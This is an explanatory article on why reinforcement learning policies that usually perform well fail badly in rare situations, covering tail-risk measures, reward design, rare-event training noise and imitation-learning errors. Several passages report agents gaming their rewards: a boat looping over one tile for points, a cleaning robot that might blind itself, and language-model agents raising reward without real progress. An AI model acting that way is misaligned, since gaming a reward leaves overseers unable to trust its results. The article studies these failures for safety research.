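# How learned policies that usually perform well fail badly in rare situations

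## What it means for a good policy to fail in rare situations

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical score for what follows, and adjusts its behaviour to raise the score. This training produces a policy, which is a rule for choosing an action based on what the program observes. Researchers have used the method to make programs that play chess and Go, drive simulated cars and control simulated walking robots.

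Many learned policies perform well in almost all situations and very badly in a few. *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (Gilbert, Dean and colleagues, 2022), a white paper on public policy for reinforcement learning, uses the phrase "tail-risk" for situations in which an agent's behaviour, "while typically optimal, turns out to be brittle and potentially catastrophic."

Simulated cars give a small example of a good policy failing in rare situations. In *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play*, Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues (2025) trained one small neural network to drive all the cars in traffic scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, which contains recordings from real roads. On 10,000 scenes held back from training, 99.8% of the cars reached their destinations and about 0.4% collided with something. The researchers then took 13 scenes in which every car had succeeded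 and moved the destinations behind the cars, so they had to turn around. Arrivals fell from 100% to 53.5%. Most of the cars that failed never reached their destinations, but 10% had a collision, where before none had.

The agent is whatever chooses the actions, here the program driving one car, and its environment is everything it deals with. The state is the full condition of the scene at one moment, including each car's position and speed and the location of the road edges. This agent observes only part of the state, namely the other cars and up to 200 points of road within 50 metres. Ten times a second, it picks an action, which is one of 91 combinations of acceleration and steering angle. The dynamics are how the environment changes in response, including both the physics of the car and what the other drivers do.

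A reward is a number that the agent receives after acting. Cornelisse and colleagues gave 1 for coming within two metres of the destination and subtracted 0.75 for a collision or for leaving the road. An episode is one run from start to finish, here at most nine seconds long, and the return is the sum of its rewards. A car that arrives without a penalty gets a return of 1, and a car that takes one collision penalty but still arrives gets 0.25. Many algorithms also discount later rewards, multiplying each by γ, a number slightly below 1, once for every step of delay, so the return becomes r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ and so on.

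A Markov decision process combines these pieces. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a distribution of starting states, a reward function, and a rule P(s′ | s, a) that gives the probability of each next state s′ after action a in state s. "Markov" means that the present state and action contain everything relevant to predicting the next state. A policy π(a | s) gives the probability of each action in each state. Training usually aims to find the policy with the highest expected return, meaning the average over all the episodes that could unfold. Driving fits this model only roughly, because a car cannot see the whole scene and the other cars are agents too. Cornelisse and colleagues use an extension for several agents with partial views, and the same terms apply there.

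### One average, many distributions

A policy run a hundred times collects a hundred returns, which differ because the starting states and the dynamics vary. Training maximizes only their mean. In *Moments Matter*, Jabs, Mohan and Lindauer (2026) point out that policies with the same return often behave very differently, and they describe two features of a distribution that the mean leaves out. Skewness is high when the extreme outcomes lie mostly on one side, and the heaviness of the tails is how often extreme outcomes occur.

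Tetteh and Fleming (2026) give a worked example in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*. They keep a separate count of unwanted events, such as entering a hazard, which they call cost, and limit its average to 25 per episode. A policy with zero cost in 90 out of 100 episodes and a cost of 100 in the other ten has a mean cost of 10. It meets the limit, even though one episode in ten has a cost four times that high. A policy with a cost of 10 in every episode has the same mean, but people would not treat the two as equivalent on a real road.

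Their measurements contain similar gaps. On a simulated navigation task called PointPush1, one policy had a mean cost of 20, but its worst tenth of episodes averaged 204. The policy barely performed the task (its mean return was about zero), so it is a poor example of a good policy with a hidden flaw. It does show that the worst episodes can have a much higher cost than an acceptable average.

The tail is the small share of episodes with the worst outcomes. Tail risk covers both how likely those outcomes are and how bad they are. A common measure of it is conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average return over the worst episodes, which make up a fixed share of the total.

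Brittleness is a separate idea. A policy is brittle if it loses a large part of its performance when the situation changes in a way that a competent agent would handle. The cars with destinations behind them fit this definition, since any licensed driver can turn around.

A bad outcome does not by itself prove that the policy was at fault. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, tested a driving policy in the simulator CARLA and counted 15 collisions with other vehicles. One of them was unavoidable under any policy, because the test route started with the car already in collision. Regret corrects for such cases. The regret of a policy π in an environment is the highest expected return J that any policy could achieve there, minus J(π). When even the best policy would do badly, π can get a low return and still have little or no regret.

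Outside toy problems, hardly anyone knows the best possible return, but sometimes there is indirect evidence of it. When Cornelisse and colleagues trained their network for 15 more minutes on the 13 altered scenes, it reached every destination, so the original policy's regret there was large. However, they tested the network on the same scenes they had trained it on, so the result is little evidence of how it would turn around anywhere else.

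### Where rare situations come from

Some rare situations belong to the training distribution, the range of situations from which the training episodes come. In the data that Cornelisse and colleagues used, about 30,000 of 4.2 million cars (0.73%) made a U-turn. Roundabouts, which were also uncommon, accounted for 15% of the scenes with the highest collision rates.

A situation can belong to the training distribution and still never appear in the training data. *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects* (2022) describes a toy world of tiles in which most episodes contain no lava. Red lava has a probability of 94%, blue 5% and purple 1%. There are 2 × 10²⁵ possible layouts, so no training run could visit more than a tiny fraction of them. The agent also cannot see the lava, so when it makes a mistake on one tile, it learns nothing about the next.

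Other situations, which researchers call out of distribution, appear in use but not in training. Sisask and colleagues trained their policy on a map of Tartu, a city in Estonia, and then ran it on CARLA's streets, which differ from Tartu's. The car stopped halfway through some tight turns, although it had room to finish them. They suspect that training on Tartu had not prepared the policy for such turns. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it.

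The label "out of distribution" also doesn't specify what has changed. Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, list five things that can change: where episodes start, what the agent observes, how its chosen actions take effect, the dynamics, and the reward. They compared published benchmarks and ran three learning algorithms in small grid worlds, and the ranking of methods depended on which part changed. For example, a policy that can handle fog obscuring its observations may still fail when ice changes the dynamics.

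Somebody can also deliberately create a situation in which a policy fails. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), a set of small test environments from DeepMind, includes a room with two boxes, one of which holds a reward. A foe uses the agent's past choices to predict its next one and puts the reward in the box the agent is least likely to open. An agent that always opens the same box would do well if the reward were usually there, but it keeps losing against the foe. The best defence is to choose at random.

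Rainbow, one of the learning algorithms in the study, arrived at a version of this defence by accident. Its agent walked into a wall until the random moves built into its training pushed it left or right, which worked until the training schedule cut random moves to 1%. An opponent can deliberately create situations that are rare in ordinary use, so their usual frequency no longer indicates how often the agent will face them. Testers also create such situations, though with better intentions, as Cornelisse and colleagues did when they moved the destinations.

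### When the reward is right and the policy still fails

A policy can also do harm because its designers rewarded the wrong thing. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) separates that fault from failures of learning, using an imaginary cleaning robot as an example. If the designers reward the robot for seeing no mess, it might switch off its vision. The objective is wrong, and perfect learning would only make the problem worse. In a failure of learning, the robot has a correct objective but might learn its methods in an office and then apply them on a factory floor, where they are dangerous.

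A year later, Leike and colleagues made the distinction measurable. Each of their environments has a reward function R, which the agent receives, and a performance function R*, which is hidden from the agent and scores how well it does what the designers want. They call a failure a specification problem if R and R* differ, and a robustness problem if the two are identical and the agent fails even though it is rewarded for the right behavior. Their boat race is a specification problem, because the agent earns reward for entering arrow tiles in the right direction and can collect as much by moving back and forth over one tile as by sailing round the course.

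"AI Safety Gridworlds" includes a lava world that tests robustness. The agent must cross a lake of lava by a bridge to reach a goal worth 50 points, and it loses one point for each step. The bridge is always in the same place during training, but in the test it is shifted one cell up or down. The agent can succeed in at least two ways. It can observe where the lava is and steer around it, or it can learn a route during training that stays well clear of the lava.

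After a million training steps, two algorithms of the time, Rainbow and A2C, averaged −72.5 and −78.5 in the test version. The best score was roughly 40, so a one-cell change to the layout led to a regret of more than 110 points. Some agents ran straight into the lava, and others bumped into the same wall for the whole episode. These were small networks that had seen only one layout in training, so the result is better evidence about that way of training than about learned policies in general.

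Leike and colleagues suggested that specification problems should have priority, though this is open to argument. They reasoned that an agent collects more reward as it becomes more robust, so training should improve robustness, whereas a faulty reward gives the agent no incentive to repair it. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) provides some evidence by rebuilding the same environments in text for language models. Without any training on the lava world, four models averaged between −54.7 and −6.5. (They had never learned the original layout either, so this tests map reading more than coping with a shift.) Smaller models trained on the lava world itself succeeded. In the boat race, training raised the reward to about 22 but left the hidden measure of real progress near zero.

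A failure pushes a policy towards robustness only if it lowers reward during training, and in the 2017 experiment the moved bridge appeared only in the test. Even when a failure does occur in training, the policy may not learn to avoid it. In another robustness problem from the set, an agent must reach a goal on an island without entering the water. Most of the models that Çağatan and Zhao trained learned to head for the water. Entering it ends the episode, and a short episode loses fewer points than a long aimless walk.

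One policy can have both kinds of fault. Sisask and colleagues penalised their cars for crossing a stop line when the light was red, but each line spanned only the lane that entered the intersection. In about 16% of the 110 red-light violations they reviewed, the car had swung into the oncoming lane and gone around the line. That is a specification failure, and they propose to fix it by changing the reward. The car stuck in a tight turn gains nothing by stopping there, so its reward was adequate. If their guess is right, it lacked experience of such turns.

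### Two meanings of "usually optimal"

A policy can have the highest possible average return and still fail disastrously in rare cases. *Risk-Sensitive Mission Planning for Multi-Target On-Orbit Inspection via Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a similar case, in which a spacecraft inspects several targets in orbit. Risky inspections earn a high return when they succeed, and only failed ones make the return negative. A policy trained only to maximise the mean return ended in a loss in 12.9% of runs. Adding a penalty on the variance of returns cut this to 7.5% and improved the worst result in 12,000 runs from −22.6 to −14.8, but lowered the mean return by about a quarter. Losses were not rare here, but the same trade-off exists when the odds of disaster are one in a million. If a policy maximises the mean return, its regret is zero, and more training on the same objective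 will not remove the disaster.

A policy may also be right in common states and mistaken in rare ones. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) shows a driving policy that learned by imitating recordings of expert drivers. When it started close to the edge of the road, it steered back too little and drifted off. Experts seldom get into that position, so their recordings seldom show how to recover. Another policy with the same design had practised in simulation, where cars often end up near the edge, and it slowed down and recovered. This is a single illustrated example, so it doesn't show how often such failures happen, but the mechanism is clear enough. Drifting off the road does nothing to improve driving in ordinary episodes, so it is an error by the standard the policy was trained to meet, and better training data can remove it.

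The gambling policy is hard to classify in the scheme of Leike and colleagues. They discuss insensitivity to risk under robustness, since the reward in the lava world is correct. But if the designers would have preferred the cautious spacecraft, then the mean was the wrong summary of what they wanted, and the fault is arguably in the specification. Both descriptions seem fair, because the reward for each step can be right while the decision to maximise its average is wrong. An investigator can't tell from a recording of one crash which sort of policy caused it without also knowing how much reward the safer choice would have given up in all the episodes where nothing went wrong.

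## Why maximising the average return leaves rare disasters in place

In symbols, the expected return of a policy π is

J(π) = E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …],

where E stands for the average over episodes. Théate and Ernst (2022), in *Risk-Sensitive Policy with Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, call a policy that maximises it risk-neutral.

Suppose a taxi operator can choose between two driving policies. Policy A earns 1 on every trip, but one trip in 100,000 includes a crash that subtracts 10,000 from the return. Its mean return is 1 − 10,000/100,000 = 0.90. Policy B drives more cautiously, never crashes, and earns 0.88 per trip. A has the higher mean, so training that maximises J would choose A.

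A fleet making a million trips a day under policy A would crash about ten times a day. After paying for the crashes, the operator would collect about 900,000 a day, compared with 880,000 under policy B. Over that many trips, the average describes the operator's income quite well, but it describes a passenger's outcome poorly, because a passenger takes one trip and either arrives or crashes.

### Measuring the tail

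Value at risk (VaR) at the 5% level is the smallest return z such that at least 5% of episodes have a return of z or less. It is 1 for policy A, because crashes are much too rare to make up the worst 5% of trips, and 0.88 for policy B. VaR therefore favours A by more than the mean does, and it would not change if a crash lowered the return by a billion.

CVaR averages over the whole tail instead of reading off its edge. For a share ρ of episodes,

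CVaR_ρ = (1/ρ) ∫₀^ρ VaR_u du.

*R2L* (2025) gives this form for returns. (Finance papers usually define both measures for losses, so the worst outcomes are the largest values and the worst 5% appears as a 95% confidence level.) In 100,000 trips under policy A, the worst 5% are 5,000 trips. One of them has a crash and a return of −9,999, and the other 4,999 each have a return of 1. These returns add up to −5,000, so their average, the CVaR, is −1.0. Policy B's CVaR is 0.88, so B now ranks above A.

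Averaging all returns at or below the VaR is a common shortcut for CVaR, but it gives the wrong answer for policy A. Théate and Ernst define CVaR this way, and their definition agrees with the integral when returns vary continuously. But policy A's VaR is 1 and none of its trips returns more than 1, so the shortcut averages every trip and gives 0.90 again. In *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall* (2002), Acerbi and Tasche compared several such definitions and showed that they can disagree when the distribution has jumps, as policy A's does.

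For any share larger than one trip in 100,000, the integral for policy A works out to 1 − 0.1/ρ.

| Measure | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean return | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| VaR, 5% | 1 | 0.88 |
| CVaR, worst 50% | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| CVaR, worst 5% | −1.0 | 0.88 |
| CVaR, worst 1% | −9 | 0.88 |
| CVaR, worst 0.1% | −99 | 0.88 |

Policy B ranks higher for every share below about 83%, so the choice of 5% hardly affects the ranking, although it greatly affects the size of the number.

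CVaR is still an average, so it can also hide rare disasters. Suppose a policy C never crashes but arrives so late on one trip in 20 that it returns −1, and returns 1 otherwise. Its mean is 0.90 and its CVaR over the worst 5% is −1.0, the same as policy A's. Looking at the worst 1% separates them, since C still scores −1 there and A scores −9. But few episodes fall into such a small share. Pérez Mendoza and Godin (2026), in *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning*, point out that this makes CVaR hard to estimate at extreme levels, which matters for algorithms that train on CVaR instead of the mean.

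### How little a rare mistake costs

If two policies behave identically except in one state, where one of them makes a mistake, their expected returns differ by p × L, where p is the probability that an episode reaches that state and L is the amount by which the mistake lowers the return. For policy A's crash, the difference is 0.00001 × 10,000 = 0.1. If the crash lowered the return by only 100, the difference would be 0.001, and increasing the return from ordinary trips by 0.2% would raise the expected return twice as much as eliminating every crash.

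The same arithmetic applies to rare successes. In *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, Ramasubramanian, Arora and colleagues (2026) show that, for rewards between 0 and 1, the expected reward equals the area under a curve that gives the probability of exceeding each possible reward. An outcome that almost never happens adds almost nothing to that area, however good it is. They trained models to make computer programs run faster. Models trained with two standard algorithms that maximise expected reward ended up copying the input program, while an objective that gives more weight to rare high rewards led to a 7.7-fold speedup when they took the best of 1,024 attempts. This is only indirect evidence about disasters, because the experiment concerned rare high rewards, but it does show that training on an average can discard rare outcomes that matter.

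Reward clipping, a common training technique, makes L smaller still. DQN, an algorithm that learned to play many Atari games, limits every reward to the interval from −1 to 1. In Ms. Pac-Man, for example, eating a ghost can earn 1,600 points, but DQN receives 1 (van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues, 2016, *Learning values across many orders of magnitude*). When most rewards lie outside the interval, the agent learns to maximise the frequency of rewards regardless of their size.

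A network learns by adjusting its parameters in proportion to its errors, so very large errors can ruin what it has already learned. Clipping helps prevent this and lets the same training settings work across games with very different scores. It works well enough on Atari, but the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that it can hide important trade-offs in applications such as healthcare or drone control.

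In the taxi example, clipping would reduce the crash penalty from 10,000 to 1. The expected penalty from crashes would fall from 0.1 per trip to 0.00001, and policy A's mean would rise to 0.99999. Its CVaR over the worst 5% of trips would be 0.9998, well above policy B's. So switching to a tail measure does not help if the training code has already clipped the rewards.

van Hasselt and colleagues offer an alternative that leaves the objective alone. Their method, Pop-Art, keeps a running estimate of the mean and spread of the values the network has to predict, and rescales them to a manageable range. Whenever the scale changes, it also adjusts the network's last layer so that the predictions in the original units stay the same. A penalty of 10,000 is then still worth 10,000 ghosts at one point each.

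### Policies that leave no margin

In cliff walking, a small task from the standard textbook on reinforcement learning, an agent must get from the bottom left corner of a grid to the bottom right, and the ten cells between the two corners are a cliff. The agent loses 1 point for each step and 100 points for stepping off the cliff, which also sends it back to the start. The optimal path runs right along the edge, since any other path is longer.

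The textbook compares two algorithms, Q-learning and Sarsa, which both explore by taking a random action 10% of the time. With four possible moves, an agent beside the cliff has a 1 in 40 chance of randomly stepping off at each step. Q-learning updates its estimates as if the agent will always take the best action next, so it learns the path along the edge, and the agent keeps falling off while it explores. Sarsa updates its estimates using the action the agent actually takes next, including random ones. It learns a longer path away from the edge and collects more reward during training.

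Sarsa avoids the edge only while falls are frequent. If the designers gradually reduce exploration to zero, both algorithms learn to walk along the edge. Suppose the finished agent then walks on a slightly slippery floor, where one in 1,000 steps beside the cliff ends in a fall. Over the ten cells beside the cliff, falls lower its average return by about 1 point, while the extra steps needed to walk one row higher would lower it by 2. The edge path therefore still has the highest expected return, even though the agent falls on about 1% of its trips.

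Control engineers had run into a related problem long before. Linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) control applies to systems whose state changes linearly, with random noise in both the state and the sensors. The designer minimises the expected cost, which is the sum of squared deviations of the state and squared control effort. Minimising this cost is the same as maximising an expected return with the sign reversed. The optimal controller combines a Kalman filter, which estimates the state from noisy measurements and past commands, with a feedback rule that turns the estimate into the next command.

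If the controller can measure the whole state directly, it needs no filter, and the system is guaranteed to stay stable even if its actuator is only a little more than half as strong as the designer assumed. *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* (Doyle, 1978) shows that no stability margin is guaranteed once the filter is included.

Doyle proved this with a system that has only two state variables. Let the real actuator multiply each command by a gain m, while the filter assumes that m is 1. If m is slightly too large, every command moves the system further than the filter predicts. The next command then responds to a wrong estimate, and the errors can grow. The system can be stable only if both of these hold:

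d + f − 4 + 2(m − 1)df > 0

1 + (1 − m)df > 0

Here d = 2 + √(4 + σ) and f = 2 + √(4 + q), where σ is the strength of the noise disturbing the state and q is the weight the cost function gives to state deviations. The lower condition requires m < 1 + 1/(df). With σ and q both at 1,000, df is about 1,135, so an actuator 0.09% stronger than assumed makes the system unstable. The margin approaches zero as σ and q grow. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare (2010) describe a milder case, in which a controller works very well at a gain of 1 but may be unstable at 0.9 or 1.1.

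The expected loss does not reflect this. The designer's model gives every gain other than exactly 1 a probability of zero, so p × L is zero for any L.

Reinforcement learning has the same problem. Venkataraman and Seiler (2018), in *Recovering Robustness in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, searched for a policy for a version of Doyle's system, starting from 30,000 random points and gradually improving each one. The best policy had an expected cost about 8% above the optimum. It was stable for gains between 0.9633 and 1.0109, a wider range than the optimal controller's 0.9802 to 1.0007 but still narrow. Venkataraman and Seiler computed the expected reward exactly instead of estimating it from trial runs, so unlucky data can't explain the fragility. They add that small manufacturing differences might make a policy trained on one robot unstable on others of the same model.

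Doyle's example is a worst case, and many LQG controllers have decent margins. Engineers also developed robust design methods in response. But the objective isn't always at fault. In *The Fragility of Learning LQG Controllers*, Lee, Tsiamis and colleagues (2026) note that some systems lack robustness under any controller. They also prove a lower bound, for any learning algorithm, on the excess cost of a controller learned from a fixed set of data, and show that variants of Doyle's example can require a great deal of data.

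### Would a larger penalty be enough?

One objection to the taxi example is that the crash penalty was too low. If the penalty were more than 12,000 instead of 10,000, policy B would have the higher mean, and CVaR would be unnecessary.

The objection has support from von Neumann and Morgenstern's 1947 theorem about preferences between lotteries, which are sets of outcomes with probabilities attached. The theorem assumes that a person can compare any two lotteries, that their preferences contain no cycles, and that mixing the same third lottery into both options does not change which one they prefer. It also assumes continuity. For example, if crashing is worse than staying parked and staying parked is worse than arriving, then there is some probability of arriving rather than crashing at which the person is indifferent between driving and staying parked. Anyone who satisfies these axioms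 chooses as if maximising the expected value of some utility function. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) restates the theorem as a basis for specifying rewards.

If the operator's preferences satisfy the axioms and the operator prefers policy B, then some crash penalty gives policy B the higher average return. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) shows that a reward that depends only on the agent's most recent experience can express these preferences only if they satisfy one more axiom. The axioms can be disputed. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that they rule out goals that cannot be compared or measured on a common scale. Someone who considers speed only to break ties on safety violates the continuity axiom. Taken literally, though, that preference would rule out driving, since all driving carries some risk. The theoretical case for the objection seems sound to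 me, but it only proves that a suitable penalty exists.

*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) examines published reward functions for self-driving cars. The researchers could use nine of these functions to compare a car that stays parked with a car that crashes halfway to its destination, and seven of the nine gave the crash a higher return.

They then used the continuity axiom to work out how much risk each reward function allows, by finding the crash rate at which driving and staying parked have the same expected return. In the taxi example, where staying parked has a return of 0, that rate is one crash in 10,000 trips, ten times policy A's rate. A designer who tolerates only one crash in a million trips needs a crash penalty about a million times the reward for a trip.

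Under the strictest of the nine reward functions, a policy could crash 2,000 times as often as a legally drunk American aged 16 or 17 and still score higher than one that left the car parked. The crash rate for drunk teenagers is a rough estimate, and one of the nine functions came from a racing game, but correcting for either would not close a gap that large.

Newer rewards are not obviously stricter. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) gives 25 for arriving, −10 for hitting a vehicle and −15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist. Counting only those rewards, a car that hit a pedestrian on 60% of its trips and arrived on the rest would average 1, while a parked car would get 0. Sisask and colleagues give 0.25 for each waypoint and multiply the collision penalty by a random coefficient between 0 and 1, to fill the simulated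 streets with different kinds of drivers. At 10 metres per second, a typical coefficient of 0.5 makes the penalty for a collision cancel the reward for four waypoints. When the coefficient is at least 0.5, a collision also ends the drive and forfeits later rewards.

These numbers probably reflect what trains well more than how bad a crash is. Eight research groups told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their rewards, and all eight had adjusted them by trial and error until the learned policy was satisfactory.

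A correct penalty would also make learning noisy. Policy A's returns have a mean of 0.90 and a standard deviation of about 32. A tester would need ten million trips to estimate that mean to within about 0.01, which is roughly the precision needed to tell A from B. Raising the penalty L doesn't help. The crash lowers the expected return by pL and causes a standard deviation of about √p × L, so the ratio between them is √p, about 0.003 here, regardless of L. Making the penalty ten times as large multiplies both the crash's effect on the average and the noise by ten, and the added noise obscures everything else the agent is trying to learn. Rescaling of the kind van Hasselt and colleagues propose can keep the updates from growing too large, but it can't supply crashes that are missing from the training data.

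The agent may also learn not to drive. A beginner that crashes on one trip in 100, with a penalty of 10,000 per crash, averages −99. Staying parked scores 0, which is better until the crash rate falls below one in 10,000. The agent can't get that good without practice, so it may just stay parked. Knox and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest starting from a policy that already drives well, or starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the driving improves. Both proposals seem sensible, but Knox and colleagues don't report results for them.

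Experiments have produced milder versions of this. In *Learning-based Autonomous Oversteer Control and Collision Avoidance* (2025), a simulated car had to recover from a skid and avoid an obstacle. Raising the weight on safety from 0.8 to 1.2 lowered the success rate, possibly because the policy became too cautious to complete the manoeuvre.

A larger penalty can also fail without making the agent overcautious. *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes agents that learn to steer around pillars. The penalty for touching a pillar was only 0.2 per step, so passing through one barely reduced the return. The researchers then trained ten agents with a penalty of 5 and ten with a penalty of 10. Neither group kept as much clearance as agents whose reward included a separate term for staying away from the pillars. The researchers tested only these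 two larger values, and a still larger one might have worked. But a contact penalty of any size has no effect on an agent that passes a pillar with a millimetre to spare, because the agent receives no penalty in training.

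## Why training rarely teaches the rare case

Suppose a dangerous situation arises in one in a million training episodes. The chance that it never arises in 300,000 episodes is (1 − 0.000001)^300,000, or about 74%. In most training runs of that length, the agent would never encounter the situation, so the penalty for handling it badly would have no effect, however large. A run would need about three million episodes to have a 95% chance of including the situation at least once.

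A policy learns little from a single occurrence of a rare case, because that occurrence produces only one noisy update among hundreds of thousands. If a car crashes after 50 actions, one recording doesn't show which of them caused the crash, or whether a different action would have prevented it.

### How rarity adds noise

Many learning algorithms average over a batch of episodes to estimate a gradient, which specifies how to change each parameter of the network to raise the expected return. Suppose that, for one parameter, an episode with the rare event contributes g to the average and every other episode contributes 0. If the event has probability p, one episode's contribution has a mean of pg and a standard deviation of about √p × g, which are in the same ratio as for the crash penalty in the taxi example. The relative variance (the variance divided by the square of the mean) is therefore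 about 1/p.

Averaging over n episodes reduces this to 1/(np). The typical error falls to 10% of the gradient when np is 100, so the algorithm needs about 100 occurrences of the event. If the event occurs in one in a million episodes, that takes about 100 million episodes.

Suppose an event occurs in one episode in a million and training uses batches of 1,000 episodes. About 999 batches in 1,000 will not contain the event, so it will contribute nothing to their gradient estimates. In the remaining batch, its contribution will be about a thousand times too large, because it is averaged over 1,000 episodes instead of a million. Many algorithms cap the size of each update, which prevents a wild jump but also discards most of the correction.

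Real episodes without the event add noise to the estimate, which makes the problem worse. Liu and Feng (2024) analyse this case in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*. Their "curse of rarity" is the problem that safety-critical events are so rare that most available data contain very little information about them. They assume that the contributions of ordinary data average out to zero, although individual contributions are not zero, and compare an estimate that uses all the data with one that sets every ordinary contribution to zero. Both are right on average, but if ordinary contributions are typically as large as critical ones, the estimate from all the data has at least 1/p times the variance of the other. Together with the factor of 1/p derived above, this makes the relative variance grow roughly as 1/p².

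The growth that Liu and Feng call exponential is exponential in "rarity", which they define as −log₁₀ p. Ten to the power of the rarity is 1/p, so the growth is less severe than the word "exponential" suggests. They expect ordinary and critical contributions to be equally large mainly at the start of training, when the network's parameters are still random, so the theorem is a better guide to early than to late training.

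One remedy Liu and Feng discuss is to train only on the critical data, as they have already done in dense reinforcement learning, a method for testing vehicles. This removes noise but doesn't add any critical events. Developers also have to decide which data are critical. In an earlier version of the paper, Liu and Feng (2022) argue that the data should include near misses as well as crashes, because the policy also needs examples of avoiding a crash.

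*Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of Rare Events* (Frank, Mannor and Precup, 2008) measures how rarity affects an easier task, estimating the expected return of a fixed policy. The rare events in the paper happen whatever the agent does, like a gust of wind that rolls a robot over. In one experiment, the policy builds and maintains a telecommunications network between ten North American cities. Nine links form a tree, so one broken link cuts the network in two, and undelivered traffic incurs large penalties. Each link fails about once every four years.

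A standard algorithm's estimates varied widely and converged slowly over 2,000 simulated decades, even though nine such links produce more than 20 failures per decade. The researchers' own algorithm converged quickly. It used importance sampling, which meant making each link fail about every 54 days in the simulator and correcting for the higher frequency. This only works if the engineers already know what the rare event is, how often it really happens, and how to make it happen more often.

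The standard algorithm in that experiment was a form of temporal-difference learning, which estimates the value of a state from the estimated values of the states that follow it. *The surprising efficiency of temporal difference learning for rare event prediction* (2024) nevertheless proves that, in systems with finitely many states, one version of this method needs far less data than direct averaging of outcomes to estimate quantities that depend on rare events. The 1/p rule therefore does not hold for every algorithm. Temporal-difference learning can piece together a path to disaster from fragments of different episodes, as long as those fragments are in the data.

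### Better policies see less danger

How often a car skids depends largely on the driver's skill, unlike how often a gust of wind hits a robot, which depends on the weather. Suppose a beginner policy skids on one trip in 100 and an improved policy on one in 100,000. In a million trips, the beginner has 10,000 skids to learn from and the improved policy has ten. As Liu and Feng point out, improving a policy therefore leaves less of the data needed to improve it further.

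The policy may also forget what it learned about a rare failure. Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues studied this in DQN, an algorithm used to play Atari games, in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (2016). DQN trains on samples from a replay buffer, which stores recent experience and drops the oldest entries as new ones arrive. If the buffer holds a million steps and each episode lasts 1,000, it contains only the latest 1,000 episodes. If the agent crashes once in 100,000 episodes, the buffer would contain no crashes 99% of the time.

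This would not harm an agent that kept a separate table entry for every state, because the entry for a dangerous state would stay the same until the agent returned there. In a neural network, all states share the same parameters, so each update for ordinary states can also change the estimates for dangerous ones. Once the buffer contains no crashes, nothing corrects those changes. Lipton and colleagues found that DQN kept returning to catastrophic states for as long as it continued learning, even in a toy problem with one continuous state variable and two actions. A larger penalty doesn't stop the cycle, because the penalty leaves the buffer along with the crash. Keeping all past experience only slows it, because the share of dangerous states in the data still shrinks toward zero.

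Their remedy is a second network, the fear model, which predicts the probability that a state will lead to a catastrophe within a set number of steps. Half of its training examples come from a permanent store of dangerous states, however rare those states have become. The main network receives a penalty proportional to the predicted danger. With the fear model, agents learned to avoid catastrophe indefinitely in the toy problems, and in the Atari game Asteroids they scored higher and lost fewer lives. These results support the explanation that missing data cause the forgetting. But agents often lose lives in Atari games, and the fear model can't learn about a catastrophe that has never happened.

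### What fills the gap

A network outputs an action for every observation, including those unlike anything in its training data. Since the same parameters produce all of its actions, training on common states also determines what it does in rare ones. This is often useful, since a policy that has learned to slow down for red cars will probably slow down for an orange one. But the policy fails when a rare state requires a different action from the common states it resembles, as happened when the imitation-trained car drifted off the edge of the road.

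In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) trained a controller to play Super Mario Bros. by copying an expert program that always jumped well before reaching an obstacle. The controller sometimes ended up right against an obstacle, where the expert had never been, and it often stayed stuck there instead of jumping. More recordings of the expert did not help, because they contained no examples of getting unstuck. The controller was a set of linear classifiers, much simpler than a modern neural network. A neural network might behave differently in front of the obstacle, but it would also have no examples of getting unstuck to learn from.

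### How small mistakes compound

Imitation learning means copying an expert's recorded actions. Its simplest form, behaviour cloning, trains a policy to predict the expert's action in each recorded state. Suppose an episode has T steps. Let εₜ be the probability that the policy chooses wrongly in the states the expert visits at step t, and let ε be the average of εₜ over all T steps.

Until its first mistake, the policy follows the expert's path, so the probability that the first mistake comes at step t is at most ε_t. After that mistake, the policy may be somewhere the expert never went, and in the worst case it does everything wrong until the end of the episode. If a step can cost at most 1, one mistake can therefore cost at most T. Adding up over all the steps gives:

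extra cost ≤ T × (ε₁ + ε₂ + … + ε_T) = T × Tε = T²ε

Ross and Bagnell (2010) showed in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* that total loss can grow with the square of the episode's length. For a car that chooses ten actions a second and errs on one in 10,000, the bound on that loss is 36 for a one-minute drive and 3,600 for a ten-minute drive. If each mistake affected only the step on which it happened, the totals would be 0.06 and 0.6.

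The bound describes the worst case, which some problems reach. On most roads, a driver who drifts slightly can steer back, so the total error is usually much lower. But behaviour cloning gives the policy little practice at steering back.

Ross and colleagues proposed DAgger (Dataset Aggregation) to supply that practice. The algorithm first trains a policy on the expert's recordings. It then lets the policy act, records the states the policy reaches, and asks the expert what to do in each one. It adds these answers to the data, trains a new policy on everything collected so far, and repeats. If the expert could take over after any mistake and limit the total penalty from that mistake to u, the extra penalty under DAgger grows roughly as uTε, where T is the length of the episode and ε is now the error rate in the states that the learned policies visit. When recovery is quick, u is small and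 the extra penalty grows in proportion to T instead of T².

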